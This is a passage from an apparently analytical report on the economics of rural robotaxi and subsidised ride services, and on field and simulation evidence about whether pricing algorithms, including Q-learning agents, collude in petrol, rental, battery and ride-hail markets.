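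But the market is still thin. The 35,000 rides work out at about 32 a day, or six per van, not far above the four trips a day in the invented rural example. The vans drove more than eight miles per ride. Most trips in a small town are shorter than that, so the vans were probably empty for much of the driving, although some of it may have been testing.

No cost per ride seems to be public. State and federal money will keep the service free through 2028, including a grant reported in KAXE's *Grand Rapids autonomous transportation program awarded $9.3 million grant* (2023). If the expanded service averaged about 1,000 rides a month until the end of 2028, as it did earlier, that grant alone would come to about $230 a ride. At three times as many rides, it would be under $80. These are poor estimates of a mature service's cost, because the project is partly a test of the technology in snow and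 the grant presumably pays for some of that work. But they suggest that the service is far from supporting itself from fares.

goMARTI has not tested whether removing the driver makes rural service affordable. The vans drive themselves about 90 percent of the time, but Minnesota law requires a licensed driver on board. According to a State of Minnesota listing updated in October 2026, an operator is still in the van at all times and helps passengers when they need it. That help may matter as much as the driving to riders who use wheelchairs.

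### Will driverless cars reach rural areas?

The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) argues that robotaxis could compete on time and cost with suburban and rural buses that run infrequently and carry few people. The main reason is that robotaxis have no driver to pay. In the earlier break-even example, paying a driver $20 an hour for an eight-hour shift would add $40 to each of the four daily trips, raising the break-even fare from $31.60 to $71.60.

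Robotaxis save much less money when they replace Uber than when they replace a bus or van whose driver is paid for the whole shift, because Uber pays drivers mostly for trips and the drivers supply their own cars.

By a rough calculation, a driverless car in Innisfil would need to make between ten and eleven trips a day to match the current total of C$16.46 a trip. This assumes that the car drives 11.5 km empty for each average trip of 11.5 km, and that it costs as much as in the break-even example, with the amounts in Canadian dollars. Running costs are then C$6.90 a trip, on top of C$100 a day for the car. Innisfil's 470 or so daily trips would keep about 45 cars that busy, while the 32 a day in Grand Rapids would keep only three. C$100 a day is probably low for today's cars, but the comparison between the towns holds at other costs too.

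Support staff widen the difference, because someone still has to clean and charge driverless cars and fetch one that gets stuck. One technician costing $200 a day would add about 40 cents to each trip in Innisfil and more than $6 in Grand Rapids.

Starting service is also slow and expensive. Boston Consulting Group (2026) estimates that setting up charging stations, parking and service staff takes up to two years in the United States, and that mapping, testing and launch take another 6 to 18 months, though some of this work can overlap. Once open, operators typically add only 250 to 300 cars a year. While cars are that scarce, an operator has reason to choose a rural town only if it would be more profitable than the next suburb. Operators must also map more miles of road in rural areas for each possible rider, which makes those areas harder to serve profitably.

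Some of these obstacles may shrink. Waymo opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on the same day in February 2026, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles each (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback*, 2026), so the long preparation time evidently does not limit a large operator to one city at a time. May Mobility aims to cut the all-in cost of its vehicles by at least half but has given no deadline (EconoTimes, *May Mobility Targets More Than 10,000 Volkswagen ID. Buzz Robotaxis by 2031*, 2026). In the break-even example, halving the car's daily cost would lower the rural fare from $31.60 to $19.10.

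Even that fare may be too high for the people who need the service most. *Regulating Robotaxis* acknowledges that buying and driving an old car may be cheaper for a while than travelling the same distance by robotaxi, and once someone owns the car, each further trip costs very little. Rural robotaxis would therefore compete mainly for people who cannot drive or cannot afford a car, and these people often have little money for fares.

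The technical evidence is also limited. Carney, Johnson Kaiser and Ahmad (2023) observed that most testing took place in cities and suburbs and did not examine rural conditions such as long drives for ordinary errands and medical appointments. Two more years of goMARTI have added experience with snow and ice, but 10 percent of the driving is still manual. If the company cannot predict which miles will need a human driver, one has to be in the van for every mile, unless someone can take over remotely.

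For the next few years, the evidence on balance favours the doubters, at least about commercial service. None of the plans covered here includes a paid driverless service in a remote rural area, and Waymo has ruled it out for now. Towns like Innisfil, with hundreds of trips a day and a city next door, are much better candidates, and an operator might reach them by extending a city zone. Driverless service in places like Grand Rapids will probably depend less on the price of the car than on whether governments pay for the service or penalise operators for neglecting quiet areas.

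### Fares where one operator serves a town

No fare data seem to exist for a robotaxi company operating without competitors in a rural town. The goMARTI vans are free, and the robotaxi services that charge are in cities. The closest case with human drivers is Innisfil, where Uber provides nearly all the subsidised rides. The average there of C$16.46 a trip is not enough to tell whether Uber charges too much, because the town has not published Uber's costs or an estimate of what a competitor would have charged.

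According to the master plan, some ordinary Uber rides cost less than the same journey booked as Innisfil Transit, even though the subsidised rides can be shared and should be cheaper. Uber said the subsidised service used an older algorithm for routes and prices, and is working with the town to switch to the newer one. This explanation is believable, but the town had not known about the difference, and it paid the extra cost on hub trips. Riders on those trips had no reason to look for a cheaper option because their own fare was fixed.

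The Town of Innisfil changed this arrangement on 1 July 2026. A single rider now pays the first C$3.25 of the fare, the town pays up to the next C$10, and the rider pays anything above C$13.25. On a C$11.70 trip, the rider pays C$3.25 and the town pays C$8.45. On a C$16.35 trip, the rider pays C$6.35 and the town pays C$10.

This gives riders on long trips a reason to care about the price, which flat hub fares did not. But it removes that reason on short trips to other places, where riders used to pay every extra dollar themselves. If the fare for a short trip rises from C$9 to C$12, the rider now pays no more and the town pays the extra C$3. Software that learns from how riders respond to prices would detect no loss of customers from such increases, up to a fare of C$13.25.

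There is no evidence that Uber has raised fares in this way. The town could check by comparing prices for trips of the same length before and after July. If short trips have become more expensive and long ones have not, the subsidy is a more likely cause than fuel or insurance costs, which would affect both.

The town also has little say over discounts. On 30 June 2026, Uber ended a promotion that had given teenagers up to 90 percent off, a decision the town describes as outside its control. A ride at the largest discount would have become ten times as expensive. The town responded with a pilot that subsidises ten trips a month for each teenager, or up to 30 for those who can show they need more, so public money now pays for part of what Uber's discount used to cover.

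## Field evidence on pricing software in markets with few sellers

No published field study seems to have isolated collusion between ride-hail algorithms. The studies of Uber and Lyft examine one company's records or compare the two companies' fares, and neither approach shows how one company's software responds to the other's. The closest evidence comes from petrol stations, rented flats, electricity markets and online shops. Software could raise prices in these markets in at least three ways. Each seller's program may learn independently that undercutting is unprofitable, rivals may take their prices from the same vendor, or a fast program may react to a slower rival's prices.

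### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that the software raised margins only where stations had competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

German fuel stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute, and price-comparison apps pass the new price on to drivers. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used these records for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. The average margin was 8.3 cents a litre after subtracting tax and the regional wholesale price.

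The database does not record which stations used software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in behaviour, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary of the final version. For each station, they tracked how often the price changed in a day, how quickly it followed competitors' changes, and how strongly it responded to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. They then used a statistical test to find the week in which each of these four measures changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this standard, mostly in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

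Stations that adopted the software might have earned higher margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, since a head office's decision to support new software should not depend on conditions at one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. In the 2021 draft, they found no effect when they used the adoption rate of a randomly chosen brand instead, as expected.

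Software can also raise margins by forecasting demand better, without affecting competition. To test for this, the 2021 draft compares stations with and without a rival in the same postcode. A lone station benefits from better forecasts as much as any other, but it has no local rival to collude with. Lone adopters' average margins did not change significantly, and their highest prices fell. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but they rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent, when both did.

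Reviews, including Bichler and colleagues, usually cite a 28 percent rise in margins at fuel stations that adopt pricing software, but that figure comes from a working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020). Clark and Ershov report almost 40 percent for places with two or three stations, and the description of a later webinar by Ershov, hosted by MSI (2024), gives 30 percent. The pattern is the same in every version, so it is more reliable than any one percentage. It also held after a change in method cut the share of adopters from 30 to 20 percent of stations. A 38 percent rise in margins adds only about 3 percent to the pump price, because most of that price is wholesale fuel and tax.

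In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that learn slowly by trial and error. Stations in these pairs also became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match any cut has little reason to cut first. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so for most pairs the higher margins were visible for only about half a year.

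The obvious weakness is that adoption is inferred from changes in how stations set prices. A station may change its habits because it has a new owner or new instructions from head office. It may also look like an adopter because its rival changes prices every hour and it tries to keep up. Assad and colleagues found many pairs with only one apparent adopter, which suggests that this second problem was not common. The evidence on price cuts is also partly circular, because the method selects stations partly for reacting faster. However, this would not explain why they reacted faster only when the rival cut its price.

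The larger gap is that nobody knows which vendor each station used. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. Another vendor, Kalibrate, has had contracts with two German brands. If both stations in a pair used the same vendor's program, the higher margins may have come from the vendor's design rather than from two programs learning independently.

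Kalibrate faces a lawsuit in California over its pricing software. The complaint accuses companies with more than 1,700 stations of using the software to coordinate prices, according to *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026). Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* reports that the complaint also describes a feature that lets stations start or join a price rise across a whole area. No court has yet tested these allegations.

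### Landlords who share a vendor

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had the vendor information that the German study lacked. They searched archived surveys, press releases and social media profiles to learn which American property managers used which pricing program between 2005 and 2019, then matched these records to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas. Until 2017, two programs, YieldStar and LRO, had almost the whole market for this software.

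During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. Both results suggest that the software responded to the market faster than human managers did.

Other results look more like coordination. Where more nearby buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. If the program only helped landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction. The number of nearby buildings that used the other program made no significant difference.

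Calder-Wang and Kim then tested for coordination more directly. In ten cities, they estimated how many tenants a building loses when it raises the rent, and which buildings those tenants choose instead. From this they worked out what each building's costs must have been if managers each maximised their own profit, and if all users of a program maximised their combined profit. Under the right assumption, the implied costs should be unrelated to factors that affect competition but not costs. The combined-profit assumption fitted better for the users of each program, but they found no significant evidence of coordination across the two programs. The estimated effect of coordination was $25 a month per flat, on about 4.2 million flats.

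The test only shows which of two explanations fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and did not observe anyone coordinating. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), points out that pooling rivals' data can change rents even if every landlord still competes, and proposes a way to separate this effect from that of collusion.

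The size of the effect is also uncertain. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, and NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis* gives its estimate as $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. That total implies about 4.5 million flats, close to Calder-Wang and Kim's number, so the two estimates disagree almost entirely about the effect on each rent. (RealPage, which owns both programs, settled a federal antitrust suit in November 2025.)

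### Batteries that share a vendor

A newer study, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), covers companies that own large batteries and sell the stored electricity. Some of them pay an outside provider whose algorithm writes their bids. The study reports that bids moved together more in regions where fewer providers served the batteries. By changing its bids in its owner's interest alone, a single battery could typically shift the regional price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour, and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases.

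The researchers then found that the bids fitted better if batteries with the same provider were run for their joint profit than if each owner sought its own profit. Any large enough group of batteries might have looked coordinated, so they repeated the test on 500 invented groups that matched the real group in number and capacity but mixed customers of different providers. None improved the fit as much as the real group.

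The battery market is a closer parallel to robotaxis than the petrol or rental markets. A battery operator has a limited stock of energy and chooses when to sell it, much as a fleet operator chooses when and where to offer its cars. The software can raise prices by holding back supply, so an investigator who looked only for matching prices might miss the coordination.

### Online shops with faster and slower software

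Brown and MacKay studied online retailers whose software changes prices at different speeds, from once a week to several times an hour, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). They found that the faster retailers responded quickly to price changes by slower rivals, and that price differences between retailers were related to how often they changed prices.

In their model, a difference in how quickly sellers can change prices is enough on its own to raise every seller's price. A slow seller knows a fast rival will respond to any price cut before it wins many customers, so the slow seller has less reason to cut. The fast seller can then charge a little less than the slow one and still earn more than it would under ordinary competition.

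The earlier two-seller ride example shows the size of this effect. When both sellers set prices at the same time, each charges 1.47 times cost. If a slow seller sets its price first and a fast seller always responds with its most profitable price, the slow seller's best price is about 1.64 times cost, and the fast seller responds with 1.55. Profits rise from 0.223 each to 0.237 for the slow seller and 0.295 for the fast one. The collusion index is about 0.38, although neither program has learned to punish the other.

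Software on Amazon can also raise prices through Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price and the others follow. According to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), the economist Leon Musolff found that repricing programs follow this pattern. The same study found evidence that prices might be lower when algorithms set both prices and advertising bids and customers find it hard to search, possibly because sellers have lower costs when their programs avoid outbidding each other for advertising. Ride-hail platforms do not get the same benefit from holding down drivers' pay, because drivers may log off when pay is low, while advertising slots remain available when bids are low.

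### Could ride-hail algorithms learn to collude?

Petrol stations in Germany sell the same fuel and can look up a rival's price in a public database within a minute. A ride-hail company has to sample its rival's quotes route by route, and doing that for a whole city every few minutes would take far more effort.

A company can also watch its own bookings, which fall when a rival cuts its fares. Suppose that both sellers in the example charge the joint monopoly price of 1.92 and one drops to 1.66. If every rider compares fares, the other loses about 40 percent of its bookings. A company with hundreds of trips an hour would notice almost at once, but one with four trips a day would need about a week before the fall stood out from ordinary variation. If only 16 percent of riders compare, the rate that Fossett and colleagues found, the loss is only about 8 percent, and the small company would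 need about five months. (These estimates require a fall twice as large as the typical random variation.)

In thin markets, then, software would struggle to learn that price cuts lead to retaliation, because the retaliation would come too late or not at all. But there is also less to gain from undercutting, because a price cut that few riders notice brings in few new riders. High fares from two rural operators would therefore be more likely to result from riders not comparing prices than from software that has learned to collude. Lee notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments. The best conditions for learned collusion in rides are probably in a busy city with only two large operators.

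Because cars move, a ride-hail rival's price changes are harder to interpret than a petrol station's. A petrol station rarely runs out of fuel, so when its price falls, someone has chosen to cut it, whereas a cheaper ride may only mean that several cars happened to be nearby. A program that retaliated against every drop in a rival's fares would start price wars by mistake, but one that ignored them would let the rival undercut it freely. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, identified the same difficulty in telling a rival's undercutting from a change in demand. Dorner doubted that self-learning programs could yet collude in complex markets and considered shared pricing software a more immediate concern. Learning software has improved a great deal since then, but it still cannot react to fares it has no data on.

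Capacity also affects how much sellers can gain by coordinating. The economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose argument appears in PYMNTS, suggest that the rent effect is small because nearly full buildings have little room for a rival's tenants and so already compete less. They apply the same reasoning to mobility platforms. In the two-seller example, sellers with cars to spare can raise their profits by about 51 percent by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If each has cars for only 41 of every 100 riders, scarcity already brings the fare to 1.80, and coordination adds only about 3 percent to profits. Collusion is therefore less of a worry on a busy Friday night, but this is less reassuring about fleet operators because they choose how many cars to run.

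### Shared software and unequal speed in ride markets

There seems to be no evidence that Uber and Lyft use a common vendor to set their fares. But a platform that sets fares for several driverless fleets, as Uber might under its robotaxi partnerships, would have a similar effect to a shared vendor. The landlords in Calder-Wang and Kim's study kept their own buildings and could reject a recommended rent, whereas a fleet that hands over its fares entirely has no control over its prices. In a small town, three robotaxi brands in the same app might therefore provide no more competition than one.

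Rivals are more likely to be able to react quickly in cities where one operator's fares are easy to predict. In Las Vegas, a rival can use Waymo's published formula to work out the fare for any trip without requesting a quote. Uber and Lyft can change their own fares from one minute to the next. If Waymo revises its rates much less often, it resembles the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's model and has less reason to cut its rates.

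There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could check the theory's prediction. If Uber's and Lyft's software is tracking Waymo's published rates, their fares on the same routes should follow within hours of Waymo's next rate change. Fares in Phoenix, where Waymo publishes no formula, could serve as a comparison.

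## Simulated markets with reinforcement-learning pricing agents

Field studies can show that prices rose after firms adopted software, but researchers rarely know what the software did. In a simulated market, they write the programs themselves, know every seller's costs, and can interfere with one program to see how the other responds. But nobody can be sure real companies use anything similar.

### How Q-learning sets a price

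Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in the two-seller market described earlier. Each could choose among 15 prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

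After each round, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next row)

Here α, the weight on new information, is 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the weight on the next round's profit, is 0.95. Suppose both sellers charge 1.70, so each earns 0.304. If the cell held 5.00 and the best value in the next row is 5.20, the cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.304 + 4.94), or about 5.04.

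The program usually charges the price with the highest value in its current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random, because it cannot learn about prices it never tries. In the main experiment, about two thirds of prices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 percent after a million. The program treats the rival's last price as part of the current situation and does not model the rival's intentions.

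### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times. They stopped a run when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The average collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation. It was 0.85 in the main experiment, which corresponds to both sellers charging about 1.77 times cost.

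To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average.

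After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Punishment would explain this better than a mechanical drift back to the usual price. The programs also priced almost competitively when they had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a cut.

The coordination was less tidy than the averages suggest. Only about a quarter of the runs ended with both sellers charging the same constant price, and in only half was each program's behaviour the best possible response to the other's. (The average loss from falling short was tiny, at 0.2 percent of profit.)

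The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Random swings in demand reduced it less, to between 0.70 and 0.80. A seller that entered and left at random hindered collusion most. The index dropped below 0.6, punishments became mild, and many price cuts were profitable. Thin ride markets may often resemble this case, since a second operator can disappear when a few drivers log off.

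At mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be about eight years at five minutes a round. A rural operator that learned from four bookings a day, with one booking per round, would need about 580 years. Prices did start to rise well before the programs settled, and a company could train its software in a simulator before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

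### The objections

The most detailed criticism is *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), which analyses a version with only two possible prices. The programs often failed to reach collusive strategies, and many of the high prices did not depend on such strategies. The paper also shows that programs that are not colluding can produce the same price drop and gradual recovery after a forced price cut, so this pattern is weaker evidence of punishment than it looks.

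Their objection about time is harder to answer. With δ at 0.95, profit after the first 100 rounds makes up only 0.6 percent of the total each program is supposed to maximise, so a program that takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn has failed to maximise it. A δ much closer to 1 would be more realistic for five-minute rounds, but Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning works badly at such values.

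The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms have to use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Such coordination would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. A firm would also have little reason to stay with Q-learning, because the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried outperformed it. They conclude that competition agencies have no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use software to carry out a cartel agreement or write it with collusive intent.

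According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suggest that programs may settle on high prices because they have not experimented enough to discover that undercutting pays. Abada and others later found no collusion when Q-learning programs experimented enough, according to Bichler and colleagues. Calvano and colleagues' results point the other way, since their index tended to be highest when programs experimented a lot and learned slowly. The two findings may be compatible, because experimentation always fades away in Calvano and colleagues' design and the programs settle only when it has nearly stopped. A rival that kept trying random prices would be much harder to coordinate with.

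Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that the way programs learn can determine whether prices become competitive. Prices did so when programs also worked out what they would have earned at prices they had not charged. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the disagreement comes from how the programs experiment. Programs that learn only from the prices they charge develop genuinely collusive strategies when they try prices at random instead of mechanically.

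This reply defends the claim that Q-learning programs can collude, but not the claim that firms would use them. The critics have the better argument about whether firms would, and Bichler and colleagues note that there is little evidence that firms set prices with Q-learning. But den Boer and colleagues also think it should be possible to build a program that performs well and colludes. Their criticism applies to the evidence from one algorithm and does not prove that better ones are harmless.

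Two other studies relax assumptions that fit ride markets badly. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues tested programs that could not observe their rivals perfectly and found that, given enough time, these also learned to collude. Both price cuts and unexpected falls in demand set off price wars. Colluding ride platforms would therefore sometimes start price wars after a quiet night, even if neither had cut its fares. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), sellers take turns setting prices. Programs with few prices to choose from reached collusive prices, but as the number of available prices grew, programs increasingly fell into price cycles that stayed above the competitive level.

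### Programs that ignore their rivals

A company that cannot easily see its rival's fares might use software that considers only its own fares and bookings. Wu and Zeevi (2026) model sellers that do this in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. Each seller's program estimates demand from past sales and charges the price that looks best, adjusted by a small random amount to keep learning. Unlike most earlier theory, the model includes random variation in demand.

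In one of their examples, a seller that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells, on average,

2.5 − p₁ + 0.4 p₂

The sellers have no costs, so each maximises revenue. The competitive price is about 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is about 2.08.

Suppose one seller ignores the other's price. If the rival's price does not move with its own, the seller correctly learns that raising its price by 1 loses 1 sale. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, the seller loses 1 sale but gains 0.4 from the rival's increase, so it seems to lose only 0.6. It then estimates sales as 2.5 − 0.6p, which makes its best price 2.08, the collusive price. Both sellers can reach that price through the same mistake, without remembering each other's prices or punishing each other.

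Wu and Zeevi prove that when all sellers ignore their rivals and gradually stop experimenting with prices, chance determines where prices settle. In three runs of their example, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. If the sellers keep experimenting strongly enough, prices converge to the competitive level, but the random price changes reduce their revenue for as long as the experiments continue.

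A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its estimates earns more than one that doesn't, so each seller has a reason to include them. When all do, prices become competitive, so sellers can't reliably collude by ignoring each other's prices.

This conclusion is less reassuring for ride markets because it depends on sellers being able to see each other's prices, and Uber and Lyft have to sample each other's quotes. Their fares probably also move together without any coordination, since rainy evenings affect both companies, and that makes the mistake easier to make. In a small town, an operator has few trips to test fares on, so it may stop experimenting early. Fares could then end up high in one town and competitive in the next only because the software tried prices in a different order. However, the model doesn't limit how much each seller can sell, and nobody seems to have tested this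 prediction in a ride market.

### Platforms that compete for drivers

Ride-hail platforms set a price for riders and a rate of pay for drivers, so they can collude on either. Koirala and Laine (2024), in *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market*, simulated two platforms that choose both. In earlier studies of other algorithms, a deep-learning version of Q-learning reached collusive prices much faster than the tabular version did, while prices set by a method that adjusts its pricing rule directly fell to the competitive level.

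Koirala and Laine used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains a neural network in small steps. PPO can set any price in a range, whereas Q-learning has to pick from a list.

The simulated city has two districts, with 5,000 riders and 1,500 drivers. Fuel costs a driver 5 per mile, public transport costs a rider 10 per mile, and each platform sets its fare and its driver pay anywhere between 5 and 20 per mile. Drivers decide which platform to work for, and riders then choose between the two platforms and public transport. Each platform's pricing program receives data on how riders and drivers divide between the platforms, but not on the other platform's fares or pay.

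Koirala and Laine varied only how quickly drivers could switch platforms. When all the drivers in a district could move to the better-paying platform in one step, pay rose until it nearly equalled the fare and profits almost disappeared, as the theory of perfect competition predicts for this model. When at most 5 percent of drivers could move at each step, pay fell towards 5 per mile, just enough to cover fuel, and both platforms earned steady profits.

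The second outcome, which Koirala and Laine call collusion, has other possible explanations. When drivers switch slowly, a raise goes to all of a platform's current drivers at once but attracts new ones only gradually. Low pay could then be the best choice for each platform separately, just as two sellers charge high fares when few riders compare apps. A patient platform might still do better by raising pay, since it could win all of its rival's drivers in as few as ten steps. If so, the programs may have been retaliating against raises, or they may never have learned that a raise increases profit later. Forcing one platform to raise pay and observing the other's response would help separate these explanations. Calvano and colleagues ran this kind of test with prices, but Koirala and Laine did not run one with pay.

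They suggest that the result helps explain why gig workers earn less. A model with two districts is weak support for a claim about real wages, but the mechanism seems plausible, especially in places where drivers have few other job options.

The extra profit in the slow market comes from the gap between driver pay and the fare, so the result does not carry over to two competing robotaxi operators, which have no drivers to underpay. The closest equivalent would be riders who are slow to switch, as they seem to be in New York, where most people open only one app. Riders in Koirala and Laine's model respond immediately to fares, so the simulation does not test whether slow riders would pay more.

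### Riders' alternatives

Riders with a good bus service can refuse a high fare. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) simulates two Q-learning platforms that each set one price for buyers and another for sellers. Each side gains from the other's presence, and users who stay out of the market get a fixed benefit. The collusion index was at least 0.55 when that benefit was low and around 0.3 when it was high. Most of the fall occurred within a narrow range of that benefit, so a modest improvement in the alternative could have a large effect or almost none, depending on where a market starts.

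The alternative in this model is abstract and could stand for a bus, a private car or staying at home. Chica and colleagues did not fit it to any real transport system.

The platforms in Chica and colleagues' model also give very little weight to future profits (δ = 0.05). In the two-seller ride example, sellers with that δ could sustain an index of only about 0.24 by threatening to return permanently to the competitive price. The comparison is rough because each platform in Chica and colleagues' model sets two prices, and they report checks that are consistent with tacit collusion. Still, indices of 0.55 and above at such a low δ suggest that some of the high prices may come from incomplete learning.

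Sellers could also gain more by colluding when riders have poor alternatives. In the two-seller example, moving from the competitive fare to the joint monopoly fare raises profits by 51 percent. If riders have no bus and no car, modelled as before, the joint monopoly fare rises from 1.92 to 2.37, the competitive fare barely changes, and the profit gain is about 128 percent. Competition keeps fares almost as low for these riders as for others, but they lose far more if sellers collude. If Chica and colleagues are right, collusion is also more likely where these riders live.

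### Two driverless fleets in three cities

*Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed simulation of competing robotaxis. It uses taxi records to model 7 to 8 p.m. in San Francisco, Washington and southern Manhattan. Each area has 10 to 18 regions, and two operators split a fleet of 374 to 1,096 cars.

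Every three minutes, each operator sets a fare for each region, at up to twice the historical taxi fare, and decides where to send its empty cars. Riders choose one of the operators or another way to travel based on the fare, the length of the trip and their hourly wage. They leave if no car becomes available within six minutes. The operators can see each other's last fares but not each other's cars or bookings. Each program trained on 150,000 simulated hours, which is more than 400 years at one hour an evening, so a real company would also have to train in a simulator.

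The table compares one operator running the whole fleet with two operators that each run half of it. In every case, the software controls fares and empty cars. The last column uses the study's counts of requests and completed trips.

| City | Fare factor (one → two operators) | Change in combined profit | Average wait (minutes) | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.88 → 0.64 and 0.67 | −15.2% | 1.6 → 1.9 | 76% → 64% |
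| Washington | 1.02 → 0.90 | −20.0% | 0.6 → 1.7 | 93% → 78% |
| Southern Manhattan | 1.02 → 0.96 | −5.5% | 1.7 → 2.0 | 80% → 68% |

Fares fell in all three cities, by up to 27 percent in San Francisco, and waits became longer. More people got a ride, but a larger share of those who requested one gave up.

Toft and colleagues report a profit loss of 7.1 percent for Washington in their summary because they compare the most profitable version of each market. The most profitable pair of operators there charged identical fixed fares and controlled only their empty cars, a setup that Toft and colleagues describe as unrealistic. When the two operators compete on fares, the loss is nearly three times as large.

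Waits probably grew because lower fares brought in more requests than the cars could serve. Toft and colleagues instead attribute the longer waits to the inefficiency of dividing one fleet into two, but waits hardly changed when two operators charged the same fixed fares as one. At those fares, the two operators also earned about as much as one in San Francisco and only about 2 percent less in the other cities.

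Dividing a fleet does so little harm here partly because a car in the model can pick up any rider in its region without driving any distance. The model therefore leaves out the economies of density that make thin markets expensive to serve. Dividing three cars spread across a county between two companies would lengthen pickups considerably.

Riders in the simulation also ignore wait times when they choose an operator. Long waits therefore don't deter riders when an operator attracts more requests than it can serve, which makes low fares more attractive to operators than they would be in reality.

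### Did the fleets collude?

Fares below the monopoly level do not show that the two operators competed fully. Toft and colleagues compare the pair with a monopolist but not with a competitive benchmark, and they leave testing for collusion to future work. In the two-seller example, the competitive fare is 23 percent below the monopoly fare, but the fare of 1.77 that corresponds to Calvano and colleagues' strongly collusive result is also 8 percent below it. The falls of 6 to 27 percent in the three cities could therefore fit either competition or partial collusion. Two fleets with too few cars would also have little reason to cut fares, even if they competed fully.

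Some of the other results point towards competition. When Toft and colleagues increased the Manhattan fleet from 450 to 1,250 cars, the two operators lowered their fare factors from 1.04 to about 0.71. With the largest fleet, they earned $20,306 in the hour, less than the $21,955 they would have earned by charging the historical taxi fare and never moving an empty car. Operators that colluded well would have earned at least the higher amount.

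Hiding the rival's fares also made almost no difference to profits. If the programs had kept fares high by watching for price cuts and punishing them, profits should have dropped when the programs could no longer see the cuts, unless they noticed them through their own bookings. This is reasonable evidence against strong collusion in Manhattan, but it doesn't rule out mild collusion.

In Manhattan, the most profitable pair of operators, which controlled only fares, earned $18,632, or 0.7 percent more than the best monopolist's $18,504. This is strange because a well-run monopoly should earn at least about as much as the pair. It could use the same number of cars and charge nearly the same fares, and the rider model generates the same total demand at a given fare whether there is one operator or two.

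The $128 difference is smaller than the normal variation between test runs, which had standard deviations of $325 and $377. The gap is much larger in a fair comparison, where a monopolist that controlled only fares earned $17,004, about 9 percent less than the pair. The monopolist charged 1.07 times the historical fare and carried 2,778 riders, while the pair charged about 0.95 times that fare and carried 3,338.

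Toft and colleagues suggest that competition may have attracted extra riders. That can't be the whole explanation, because the monopolist could have attracted them too by lowering its fares. The monopolist's program had probably settled on fares too high to maximize its own profit. If so, researchers should be careful about using a trained program as the monopoly benchmark, since a poorly trained one would make a competing pair look more collusive than it is.

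### Unequal fleets and unequal incomes

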